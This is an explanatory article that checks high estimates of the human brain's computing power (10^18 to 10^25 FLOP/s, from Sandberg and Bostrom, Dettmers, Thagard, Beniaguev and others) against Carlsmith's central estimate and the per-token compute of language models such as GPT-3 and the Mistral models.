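# High estimates of the brain's computing power, checked against large language models

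## What is being compared, and in what units?

Estimates of the human brain's computing power state how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform to match a brain, or to simulate one. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page that collects these estimates, lists published figures from 10^12 to 10^28. One high estimate, based on a detailed model of a single nerve cell, is about 10^21 operations per second for the whole brain. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes fluent prose at roughly 10^12 to 10^13 operations per second, which is a hundred million to a billion times less.

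The gap may exist because the high estimate is wrong or because the language model does only a small part of what a brain does. The two numbers may also measure different things, in which case both can be right.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

All these figures are based on the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. A FLOP is a unit of work, while FLOP/s, floating point operations per second, is a rate. The two cannot be meaningfully compared, just as kilometres cannot be compared with kilometres per hour. They are easy to confuse in the literature because some writers use "FLOPS" for the rate and others use "FLOPs" for the plural.

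An AI system has two compute figures, one for training and one for running. Training compute is the total FLOP developers use to produce the system by running it on many examples and adjusting it as they go. Running compute is what the finished system uses, stated either per item (FLOP per image or per word) or, if the speed is known, in FLOP/s. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a photograph. It needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, so at ten images per second it would run at 10^11 FLOP/s. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much as classifying one image.

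The 10^11 in this example is the figure to compare with a brain estimate in FLOP/s. Comparing a brain with the 10^19 requires multiplying the brain's rate by a length of time. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP by age 30.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) lists a peak rate of 10^15 to 4×10^15 FLOP/s, in the number formats usual for AI, for Nvidia's H100, a chip that data centres use to train and run AI systems. The rate depends on precision, because shorter numbers are quicker to multiply, but a factor of four matters little when the estimates in dispute differ by many powers of ten. If the chip's rate is rounded down to 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain at 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to a thousand chips, a brain at 10^21 to a million, and a brain at 10^25 to ten billion. Shiller estimates that the AI chips produced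 worldwide in 2025 had a combined peak capacity of very roughly 10^22 FLOP/s. At that pace, it would take about a thousand years to make enough chips for one brain at the top of the range.

These chip counts cover only arithmetic, but a computer also has to store information and move it to the right place in time. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the simulated connections, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith, who reports the case, assumes that memory and other resources are sufficient. Most brain estimates in FLOP/s need the same assumption.

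### Neurons and parameters

The human brain contains around 10^11 neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. A neuron receives most of its signals through its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends its own signals down a long fibre called the axon. A synapse is the point where one neuron's axon meets another neuron, usually on a dendrite. The brain has some 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the axon. When the spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of this effect as a single number, the synaptic weight, and learning happens partly through changes in these weights.

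In the simplest model, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the sum is large enough, but real dendrites do more than add. The single-neuron complexity argument depends on how much more they do. According to this argument, one neuron computes as much as a large artificial network, so the whole brain's computing power must be very high in FLOP/s.

A language model is an artificial network whose parameters, often many billions of numbers, are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model runs. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, roughly one multiplication and one addition, a rule of thumb that Shiller also uses. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.4×10^10 FLOP per token, or 1.4×10^12 FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second. Some models use only a fraction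 of their parameters for each token, and for these the rule applies only to the active parameters.

A parameter is loosely similar to a synaptic weight, since both scale a signal passing from one unit to the next. But the computer uses every active parameter for every token, while a synapse transmits a signal only when a spike arrives, and most neurons are silent most of the time.

### The central estimate

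Counting those arrivals is the most common way to put a number on the brain. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, did so in a long report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, for which he consulted more than 30 experts. The core of the calculation, as he sets it out in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), is short:

- On average a neuron spikes about 0.1 to 1 times per second, a lower rate than many earlier estimates assumed.
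- With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, this makes roughly 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals of a spike at a synapse every second.
- One FLOP per arrival covers a simple model of the effect on the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case the simple model leaves out something important.

The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning fits within the same range, though he counts this among his largest uncertainties. He also expects the brain's other signals (slow-spreading chemicals, electric fields, the activity of non-neuronal cells) to add little, because they are slower, less precisely aimed, less common or less clearly relevant to what the brain achieves.

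Carlsmith roughly checked his estimate by scaling up from machine vision. A small image classifier processing ten images per second uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. He guessed what share of the brain's capacity goes into the comparable task and how much more compute a machine would need to match a person at it. This gave 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The agreement between this range and that estimate is only weak support, because he describes both guesses as "very made-up".

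He concludes that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s could more likely than not match the brain's performance on tasks, provided that someone can write or train the software, which he warns could be very difficult. He sees less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. The tasks he means are cognitive ones with inputs and outputs, such as writing code within an hour to solve a complex software problem, or reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. His definition does not include consciousness.

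These probabilities leave more room for high figures than the headline number of 10^15 suggests. Together they allow up to a 50% chance that the requirement is between 10^15 and 10^21, which includes the lower part of the high range. Carlsmith also warns that his choice of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low numbers. He found that much depended on where an expert placed the burden of proof. Some started with simple models of neurons and wanted evidence before adding detail, while others started with the full biological complexity and wanted evidence before leaving any of it out. Neuroscientists cannot yet settle this disagreement because nobody can record all the inputs to a single neuron in a living brain.

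The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is still in use. The research organisation Epoch AI started from it in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, to set the running compute that a machine needs for the tasks that are hardest to automate. Reasoning that the brain is highly efficient, Epoch AI raised the figure by one to two orders of magnitude, to 10^24 FLOP per year, or about 3×10^16 FLOP/s. The uncertainty is two orders of magnitude either way, which gives a range of 3×10^14 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. Shiller used 10^15 unchanged for a human brain when estimating how many "digital minds" future hardware could run. Both rely on Carlsmith, so their agreement with him adds no evidence.

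Other recent figures are somewhat higher. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10^16 FLOP/s from published estimates that it puts at 10^15 to 10^17, and uses the number only as a reference unit. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) arrives at 8.6×10^16 to 1.7×10^18, which just reaches the high range. Most of that difference comes from its assumption that every neuron fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, whereas Carlsmith uses an average of one or fewer.

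### Three claims that share a unit

A sentence such as "the brain is worth 10^21 FLOP/s" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may not count against the others.

A high estimate may be an emulation claim, which says how many FLOP/s it takes to simulate the brain's mechanisms in a given degree of detail. According to AI Impacts, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a simulation of spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s, one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour in detail 10^22, and one that extends to the chemistry of metabolism 10^25. For a simulation that follows the random behaviour of single molecules, Sandberg and Bostrom reached 10^43. The figure therefore depends on the detail as much as on the brain. Simulating a system can take a lot of computation even if the system itself computes nothing, as with the molecules in a cup of tea.

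A capacity claim is a claim that the brain itself does useful computation equivalent to some number of FLOP/s. Epoch AI presents Carlsmith's result this way in *GATE*, writing that the brain "does the equivalent of" 10^15 FLOP/s. It is hard to say exactly what would make such a claim true. Brains do not perform floating point arithmetic, as Shiller points out, so any such number depends on how the brain's activity is converted into floating point operations, and there is more than one way to do that.

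The last kind of claim is the requirement claim, that any machine needs about a certain number of FLOP/s to do what people can do. Carlsmith gives a probability of at most 10% to one such claim, that a machine would need at least 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith uses an analogy to distinguish an amount that is enough from the minimum needed. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. You count the bricks in a bridge that already stands there and find 100,000. You now know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you don't know how few would do, because you have studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building. Carlsmith's own figure of 10^15 is likewise an estimate of how much would probably be enough, and he adds that the true minimum could be lower than every estimate he derived from the brain.

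The analogy also shows why capacity claims are awkward. If the old bridge is made of steel, you can still work out how many bricks would do the same job. But you can't say how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to until someone specifies what the equivalence is for. Carlsmith therefore declines to give a figure for the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain. Writers who cite him are not always so careful. *GATE* first treats his estimate of what would be enough as an estimate of what the brain does, and then, after the upward adjustment, as a minimum that machines need.

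The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks in close to the most efficient way possible, using most of its resources. For such tasks, a sound estimate of how much computation the brain does would be close to the minimum they require. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, but anyone who argues from the brain's high capacity to a high requirement needs an assumption like it.

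The relevance of a language model to a high estimate therefore depends on what is being estimated. If a model running at 10^13 FLOP/s does a task as well as people do, that alone shows that the task does not require 10^21 FLOP/s. It does not directly show how much computation it would take to simulate the chemistry of a neuron. Using the model as evidence against a claim about the brain's capacity requires the extra premise that a brain would not use vastly more computation on a task than a machine does.

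## Where do brain estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s come from?

Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Writers who reach 10^18 or more assume about the same number of neurons but change another assumption. Some recompute every synapse each millisecond rather than only when a spike arrives. Some allow far more computation per neuron because of its dendrites, and some count proteins instead of synapses.

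### The ordinary calculation

Older estimates often use a much higher firing rate, but recordings from living brains mostly show 0.01 to 10 spikes per second. Even these rates may be too high, because electrodes are more likely to pick up active cells than quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. Lennie (2003) avoided this bias by starting from the brain's energy supply. He estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex, and calculated that 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith gives this kind of evidence the most weight.

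Many of the earlier estimates he reviews use a rate closer to 100 spikes per second. At that rate, the same calculation gives 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s. The higher firing rate alone is therefore enough to put the result in the high range, though the brain's energy supply probably could not sustain it.

Modeling a spike's arrival at a synapse can take as little as one FLOP, because a spike is all-or-nothing and a program only has to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Sarpeshkar (2010) estimated at least 40 FLOP per spike, because the channels that a spike opens at a synapse close gradually, and the rise and fall of the current over some 20 milliseconds can affect when the receiving neuron fires. Carlsmith's range, which goes up to 100 FLOP, includes this figure.

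### Updating every synapse each millisecond

The ordinary calculation counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many simulation programs instead advance in fixed time steps and recompute every part of the network at each step, whether or not anything has happened there. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spike arrivals. If each update takes ten FLOP, the total is 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s.

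This increase comes from how operations are counted, not from any discovery about the brain. If a synapse does nothing between spikes except keep its weight, a program can skip it until the next spike. Carlsmith assumes this is the case, and says his budget could be a few orders of magnitude too low if he is wrong. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009), whose team included researchers at IBM, used this method in their simulations, updating neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived. They still estimated that simulating the human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. In the same year, a magazine article cited one of them, Dharmendra Modha, for a figure of 4×10^16 operations per second for a computer comparable to the brain, which is lower by a factor of at least 25.

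The best-known figures of this kind come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to copy a brain into a computer at different levels of detail. At the low end, a model that tracks the average activity of groups of neurons needs 10^15 FLOP/s. In the high range, a model of the spiking network needs 10^18, one of electrophysiology (the voltages and ion currents along each cell's branches) needs 10^22, and one of the metabolome (the chemicals taking part in the cell's metabolism) needs 10^25. Adding the states of protein complexes raises the figure to 10^27.

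Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each level. The more optimistic of their two projections, which AI Impacts reproduces, gives 2019 for the spiking network, 2033 for electrophysiology and 2044 for the metabolome.

The lowest of the three figures, 10^18 for the spiking network, may be ten times too low. Carlsmith remarks that it looks inconsistent with the method Sandberg and Bostrom use for the other levels. Their inputs appear to be 10^15 entities, 10 FLOP for each and 1,000 time steps per second, which multiply to 10^19. A factor of ten is small compared with the factor of ten million between the spiking network and the metabolome, but it shows how rough the numbers are, which is also Carlsmith's impression of the whole set.

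At a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, an informal poll produced a rough consensus that the necessary detail lay somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. The range from 10^18 to 10^25 therefore reflects a small group's opinions about how much biology matters, converted into FLOP/s. Carlsmith warns that strong selection effects probably determined who attended. People who doubt that a brain can be copied at all, or who think a much simpler model would do, had less reason to go.

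A single researcher's figures can differ even more depending on how detailed the simulation is. Henry Markram, who led a large European project to simulate the brain, spoke of 10^18 operations per second for a very detailed simulation. In a 2018 video, he gave about 4×10^29 FLOP/s for a simulation at the level of molecules.

### Allowing more for dendrites

Another way to reach a high estimate is to assume more computation inside each neuron, as the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did in 2005. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total, and a reset time of five milliseconds, which lets each connection act up to 200 times per second. This gives about 10^16 events per second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per event to account for how signals interact in the dendrites. The result is 10^19 calculations per second, which he offered as an upper bound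 for simulating a person's brain closely enough to preserve their personality.

The event rate contributes about as much to this estimate as the thousand calculations per event. Kurzweil assumes that each connection acts every five milliseconds, which is its maximum speed, while the energy evidence suggests an average of one spike per second or less. Keeping his 1,000 calculations but using Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gives 10^16 to 10^17 calculations per second, which is within the ordinary range. In the same book, Kurzweil also scaled up from working simulations of parts of the brain, and got 10^14 from sound localisation and 10^15 from the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement.

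Carlsmith uses a toy example to estimate how much computation dendrites add, following a suggestion from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. In the simplest model, a neuron with 1,000 inputs adds them up and applies one nonlinear step, such as a threshold. At one FLOP per addition and ten for the nonlinear step, this takes 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic branches, each branch adds up its 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step, and the cell body combines the ten results. The total rises to 1,120 FLOP, an increase of only 11%. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more of these branch points than inputs, and even one nonlinear step per input would raise the total only about elevenfold.

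Carlsmith points out that the example compares the branches with a model that already processes all 1,000 inputs at every time step, whereas his own budget includes FLOPs only for the spikes. At one spike per second per input, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives on average one spike per millisecond, which requires one FLOP. If a program also has to evaluate 100 or 1,000 dendritic branches in that millisecond, the budget can easily grow by a factor of 100 or 1,000. The amount of compute that dendrites add therefore depends on how often the program must evaluate them, which nobody has established.

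Two models of the whole neuron also fall short of 10^18 FLOP/s, even though both run continuously, whether or not the neuron fires. Izhikevich's simple spiking model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic description of how ions flow through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the same number of neurons. Reaching 10^18 requires a much more elaborate model of the cell.

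### Dettmers and the cerebellum

Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued for such a model in a 2015 blog post. He objected that the usual calculation, which he attributed to Kurzweil and which assumed about 200 spikes per second, left out much of a neuron's processing. His main evidence was the dendritic spike, a surge of voltage within a dendrite that may or may not make the whole cell fire. Researchers had shown in 2013 that these spikes matter for information processing. According to Dettmers, a neuron with dendritic spikes is about as complex as a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers. Convolutional networks were then the standard artificial networks for image recognition.

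Dettmers's total, as Carlsmith reports it, is 1.075×10^21 FLOP/s. Dettmers called his estimate a lower bound because he had left out the proteins and genes that also take part in a neuron's work. That follows only if the inputs he did include are right, and some of them are inconsistent. He gives the adult brain 86 billion neurons and about 10 trillion synapses, which is fewer than 120 synapses per neuron, but he also gives averages of 5,000 to 15,000 synapses per neuron in the cerebrum and 25,000 in the cerebellum.

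Most of Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s comes from the cerebellum, which holds about three quarters of the brain's neurons. He built his calculation around its Purkinje cells, which are very large and have about 100,000 synapses each. He concluded that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation, but that the cerebrum does almost everything important and uses the cerebellum for predictions and corrections. If he is right, the estimate is hard to use for working out what human thinking requires, because most of the computation it counts only assists the cerebrum.

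### Counting proteins

In 2002, the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that the brain's processors might include proteins as well as neurons. Proteins in a cell switch each other on and off, and a chain of such switches can in principle compute. Thagard assumed about a billion proteins per neuron and 100 billion neurons, and arrived at 10^21 calculations per second.

This estimate depends on the premise that a protein's changes count as calculations that the brain uses. It has little to do with spikes, so better measurements of firing rates or dendrites would not change it. Proteins do much of the same work in neurons as in liver cells, repairing them, feeding them and keeping them alive. Carlsmith counts a process in the brain as part of thinking only if it at some point changes the signals that a cell sends to other cells. Under this test, a model could summarise many proteins by their joint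 effect. Thagard himself conceded that it might not be legitimate to count each protein as a processor.

Thagard also makes an arithmetic error in the passage that Carlsmith quotes, giving a billion times 100 billion as 10^17 instead of 10^20. Tuszynski's 2006 estimate, also 10^21, assumes instead that microtubules (protein tubes that help give a cell its shape) perform computations.

### One simulated cell and a seven-layer network

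The estimates so far rest largely on assumptions about what a neuron does. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tried to measure how complicated a neuron's behaviour is by training artificial networks of different sizes to imitate it. Their measure is the size of the smallest network that succeeds. They released a first version of their paper in 2019, revised it in 2020 and published it in the journal *Neuron* in 2021. Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), reprints the paper.

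The neuron was simulated because nobody can record all the inputs of a living cell. The group used an existing computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's somatosensory cortex, the area that processes touch. Pyramidal cells are the most common excitatory neurons in the cortex, and those in layer 5 are among the largest. The model divides the cell into 639 compartments and computes the voltage in each by solving thousands of linked equations. Each compartment received one excitatory and one inhibitory input, for a total of 1,278. Together, these inputs delivered as many spikes as 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses firing four times per second.

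The group ran this cell for more than 200 hours of simulated time with random input. They then trained networks to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired, millisecond by millisecond, from the preceding input spikes. They had first checked the method on a very simple neuron model, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with one artificial unit between input and output was enough to imitate that model, so the method can find a small network when one is enough.

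It did not find one for the pyramidal cell. Fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives signals from every unit in the layer before, failed even when they were deep and wide. A temporal convolutional network, which slides the same set of filters along the record of past input, worked with seven layers of 128 channels each and the last 153 milliseconds of input. Other networks of five to eight layers also met the group's standard for a good fit.

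The seven-layer network explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage below the firing threshold. For spikes, the group reported a score of 0.9911, where guessing would score 0.5. This means that, given a random millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it did not, the network rates the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.11% of the time.

The network's predictions are accurate, though less so than they sound. The cell fired about once per second, so nearly all milliseconds contain no spike. To turn the network's scores into spikes, the group chose a threshold that gave a false alarm in 0.2% of these empty milliseconds, or about two per second. That is about two false alarms for every real spike, though some will be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, which count as errors. The network also performed well on kinds of input absent from its training,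 such as bursts of synchronised spikes on a few branches.

The group then traced the complexity largely to one type of receptor. An NMDA receptor is a protein at a synapse that lets current through only if the voltage around it is already raised. Its effect therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the group removed the NMDA receptors from the model, and raised the input so that the cell still fired about once per second, a network with a single layer of 128 units met the group's standard, scoring 0.9913 with only 43 milliseconds of input. The best single-layer network for the cell with NMDA receptors scored 0.9769, well short of that standard.

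Across 137 trained networks, modeling the cell consistently took deeper and wider networks with its NMDA receptors than without them. The number of layers needed is less certain. Beniaguev and his colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller one and they searched only two families of networks. They suspect that the bound is fairly tight, since the method did find a tiny network for the simple neuron. Later work on reduced neuron models, which are small models that reproduce most of what a detailed simulation does, can test whether they are right.

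### From one cell to a whole brain

Carlsmith used the 2020 version of the paper to estimate a figure for the whole brain, which the paper itself doesn't give because its experiment concerned one cell. Each millisecond, the first layer of the network combines 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds in 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers take another 3.4 million of these multiply-adds. The total is roughly 10^7 multiply-adds per millisecond, or 10^10 per second. A multiply-add is two FLOP, so simulating one cell takes 2×10^10 FLOP/s. Beniaguev told Carlsmith that this looked about right. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2×10^21 FLOP/s.

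The last multiplication assumes that every neuron in the brain is as complicated as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, but most are not. About three quarters of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are granule cells, which are among the smallest neurons and have only a few short dendrites. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Counting only these gives 1.6×10^10 neurons times 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 3×10^20 FLOP/s.

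The remaining estimate of 3×10^20 FLOP/s may still be too high, because the cortex also contains many smaller cells and several kinds of inhibitory neuron that the experiment did not cover. It may also be too low, because the simulated cell came from a rat and human cortical neurons could be more complex. Beniaguev and his colleagues suggest using their method to compare species, but they did not do so in this experiment. The correction for granule cells lowers the total by only a factor of about six. For the estimate to fall below 10^18, the average cortical neuron would have to require about 300 times less computation than the simulated one.

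The sum also overstates the computation needed per cell, because it counts operations for every input at every time step, whereas the ordinary calculation counts them only for spikes. The 1,278 inputs together receive about 16 spikes per millisecond, so roughly 99% of the numbers entering the first layer are zeros. A program that skipped the zeros would need only about 70,000 additions per millisecond in the first layer, instead of 5.7 million multiply-adds. This would cut the total number of operations by more than half, and the six later layers would account for nearly all of the remainder.

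Whether the program skips the zeros matters more for the comparison with the cell that lacked NMDA receptors. The single-layer network for that cell combines 1,278 inputs over 43 milliseconds in 128 units, which takes 7 million multiply-adds per millisecond. It needs only about a quarter less computation than the seven-layer network if the program computes everything, but tens of times less if the program skips the zeros. The NMDA receptors clearly make the cell harder to imitate, but how much they add in FLOP/s depends on whether the zeros are counted.

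Carlsmith also made a much rougher estimate for the detailed model that the network was imitating. Because the group reported that their network ran about 2,000 times faster than this model, he multiplied his estimate for the network by about 1,000. This gives 10^24 FLOP/s for a whole brain, a figure he marked with a question mark. Part of the speed-up comes from running the network on graphics processors, so it is a poor guide to the number of operations. Still, both estimates are for the same cell with the same inputs and nearly the same output. If the gap between them is anything like a thousandfold, most of the operations in the detailed simulation hardly affect when the cell fires.

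### Which claim each figure makes

The table sets out the estimates with the claim that each one supports. Carlsmith's figure comes first for comparison.

| Author | Year | FLOP/s | Method | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2020 | 10^13 to 10^17 | Spikes arriving at synapses, 1 to 100 FLOP each | Enough to match people on tasks; the true requirement may be lower |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 10^18 | Spiking network in fixed time steps | Emulation |
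| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 10^22 | Voltages and currents within each cell | Emulation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 10^25 | Chemistry of metabolism | Emulation |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 10^19 (calculations) | 10^16 synaptic events per second, 1,000 calculations each | Emulation, as an upper bound |
| Thagard | 2002 | 10^21 (calculations) | Proteins as processors | Capacity |
| Dettmers | 2015 | 10^21 | Dendrites and cerebellum, neurons as small convolutional networks | Capacity, which he then uses as a requirement |
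| Carlsmith, from Beniaguev and colleagues | 2020 | 2×10^21 (3×10^20 for the cortex alone) | Network that imitates one cell, times the number of cells | Emulation of each neuron's output |

Most of the high figures are estimates of the computation needed to emulate the brain by copying its parts, and none is an estimate of the least computation needed to do a given task. The figure of 10^25 would be hard to defend as anything other than an emulation estimate, since a limit based on the brain's energy use puts its capacity at about 10^22 operations per second at most.

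The Beniaguev result is harder to classify. It measures the size of a network that can predict a neuron's output, which concerns emulation. But the group also suggests that, under certain assumptions, the network's size could serve as an index of the neuron's computational power, which would make it evidence about capacity. The assumptions are needed because a system that is hard to simulate may not be able to do much computing itself. In Carlsmith's example, forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but the hurricane cannot do what a supercomputer does.

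Dettmers is the only one in the table who openly moves from estimating the brain's computing capacity to estimating what a machine would need to match human intelligence. He argued that a technological singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century because computers would not reach the brain's computing power soon enough. This argument works only if a machine cannot reach human-level intelligence with much less than 10^21 FLOP/s.

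## How much compute do language models run on, and what can they do with it?

The compute needed to run a language model is easier to estimate than the brain's, because the model is a known sequence of arithmetic operations. If the developer has published the model's size, the number of operations can be estimated to within a factor of a few. Companies keep the sizes of the leading commercial models secret, but the prices they charge still give a rough upper limit on the compute used.

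### The two-FLOP rule

The rule of about two FLOP per parameter for each token follows from how a model is built. Nearly all of its parameters are weights in layers that turn one list of numbers into another, and the numbers for each token pass through every layer once. A layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and puts out 1,000 has a million weights, one for each pair of input and output. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, derives a cost of 2N FLOP for N weights in this way.

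Models that use only some of their parameters (the "active" ones) for each token are usually "mixtures of experts". Their layers contain many blocks of weights, and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. The computer skips the others but still has to keep them in memory.

The rule leaves out most of the cost of attention, the step in which the model compares a token with the earlier tokens in the text and takes information from the relevant ones. This cost grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the average cost per token, including attention, as roughly

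2N + 2 × (number of layers) × (tokens in the text) × (width),

where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent one token. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and can handle 2,048 tokens at a time. At that length, attention adds about 5×10^9 FLOP to the 3.5×10^11 from the parameters, or 1.4%.

Current models handle much longer texts. Mistral Medium 3.5, a 2026 model from the French company Mistral AI, accepts 256,000 tokens, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*. If a model with GPT-3's layers and width processed a text that long, attention would take 6×10^11 FLOP per token on average, nearly twice as much as the parameters. Attention would take more than that for the last tokens, bringing the total for each to about 4.5 times what the simple rule gives. The rule is off by less than a factor of 10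 even in this example, which is pessimistic because many developers now use forms of attention that need less compute.

The rule also applies to the tokens a model reads, so a model that summarises a long report does most of its arithmetic on the report itself.

### Models with published sizes

People speak at about 150 words per minute, or a little over three tokens per second. GPT-3 uses 3.5×10^11 FLOP per token, so it needs about 10^12 FLOP/s to produce text at this pace.

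OpenAI has never confirmed the size of GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A widely repeated figure is 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion are active. If that is right, GPT-4 needs 5.6×10^11 FLOP per token, only 1.6 times as much as GPT-3.

Mistral AI publishes the sizes of its open models. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. At two FLOP per active parameter, it needs about 8×10^10 FLOP per token, or roughly 10^13 FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second (about thirty times the speed of speech). Mistral Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters, so it needs at most 2.6×10^11 FLOP per token. Mistral Small 4, from March 2026, uses 6.5 billion of its 119 billion parameters for each token, according to NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026). By the same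 rule, all three models need less compute per token than GPT-3 did in 2020.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at speaking pace | FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.5×10^11 | 1.2×10^12 | 3.5×10^13 |
| GPT-4 (unconfirmed) | 280 billion | 5.6×10^11 | 1.9×10^12 | 5.6×10^13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | up to 128 billion | up to 2.6×10^11 | up to 9×10^11 | up to 2.6×10^13 |
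| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | 8.2×10^10 | 2.7×10^11 | 8.2×10^12 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 6.5 billion | 1.3×10^10 | 4×10^10 | 1.3×10^12 |

### Closed models, bounded by price

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their best models. But they charge by the token, and a company that covers its costs can't spend more on computing a token than it charges.

Suppose a model costs $20 per million output tokens, or $0.00002 per token. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour and the model uses about a third of the chip's peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, a dollar buys about 5×10^17 useful FLOP, so a token takes at most 10^13 FLOP. At 100 tokens per second, the model runs at no more than 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's best guess for the brain.

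The rental price and the one-third utilization rate are assumptions, but an older chip gives a similar result. Carlsmith lists the V100 at about 10^14 FLOP/s and $10,000 in 2020. If it ran at full speed for three years, it would provide about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, excluding electricity costs, or a third of that at one-third utilization.

Some of the assumptions could make the limit too low. A company that owns newer chips, or calculates with shorter numbers, may get several times more FLOP per dollar, and it may sell tokens below cost to win customers. But other considerations suggest that the true figure is well under the limit. The price has to cover staff, research and profit, and chips that generate text often sit idle until data arrives from memory, so they may do useful arithmetic at much less than a third of their peak rate. By the two-FLOP rule, a model that used 10^13 FLOP per token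 would need about five trillion active parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Mistral Large 3.

Even large errors in these assumptions don't bring the price limit near the high estimates for the brain. If the company sold tokens at a tenth of their cost and also got ten times as many FLOP per dollar as assumed, the limit would rise to 10^17 FLOP/s. For a model to use 10^21 FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second, each token would have to take 10^19 FLOP, which would cost about $20 at the assumed rate, or $20 million per million tokens.

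### From fluent text to open problems

GPT-3 was the first model to convince many people that a machine could write. In the essay *GPT-3*, Gwern Branwen called its output "creative, witty, deep, meta, and often beautiful". It was much less reliable when the text had to make sense. In 2020, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus gave it 157 tests of common sense, such as continuing a short story about an everyday situation. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports that it succeeded in 71, failed in 70 and gave flawed answers in 16.

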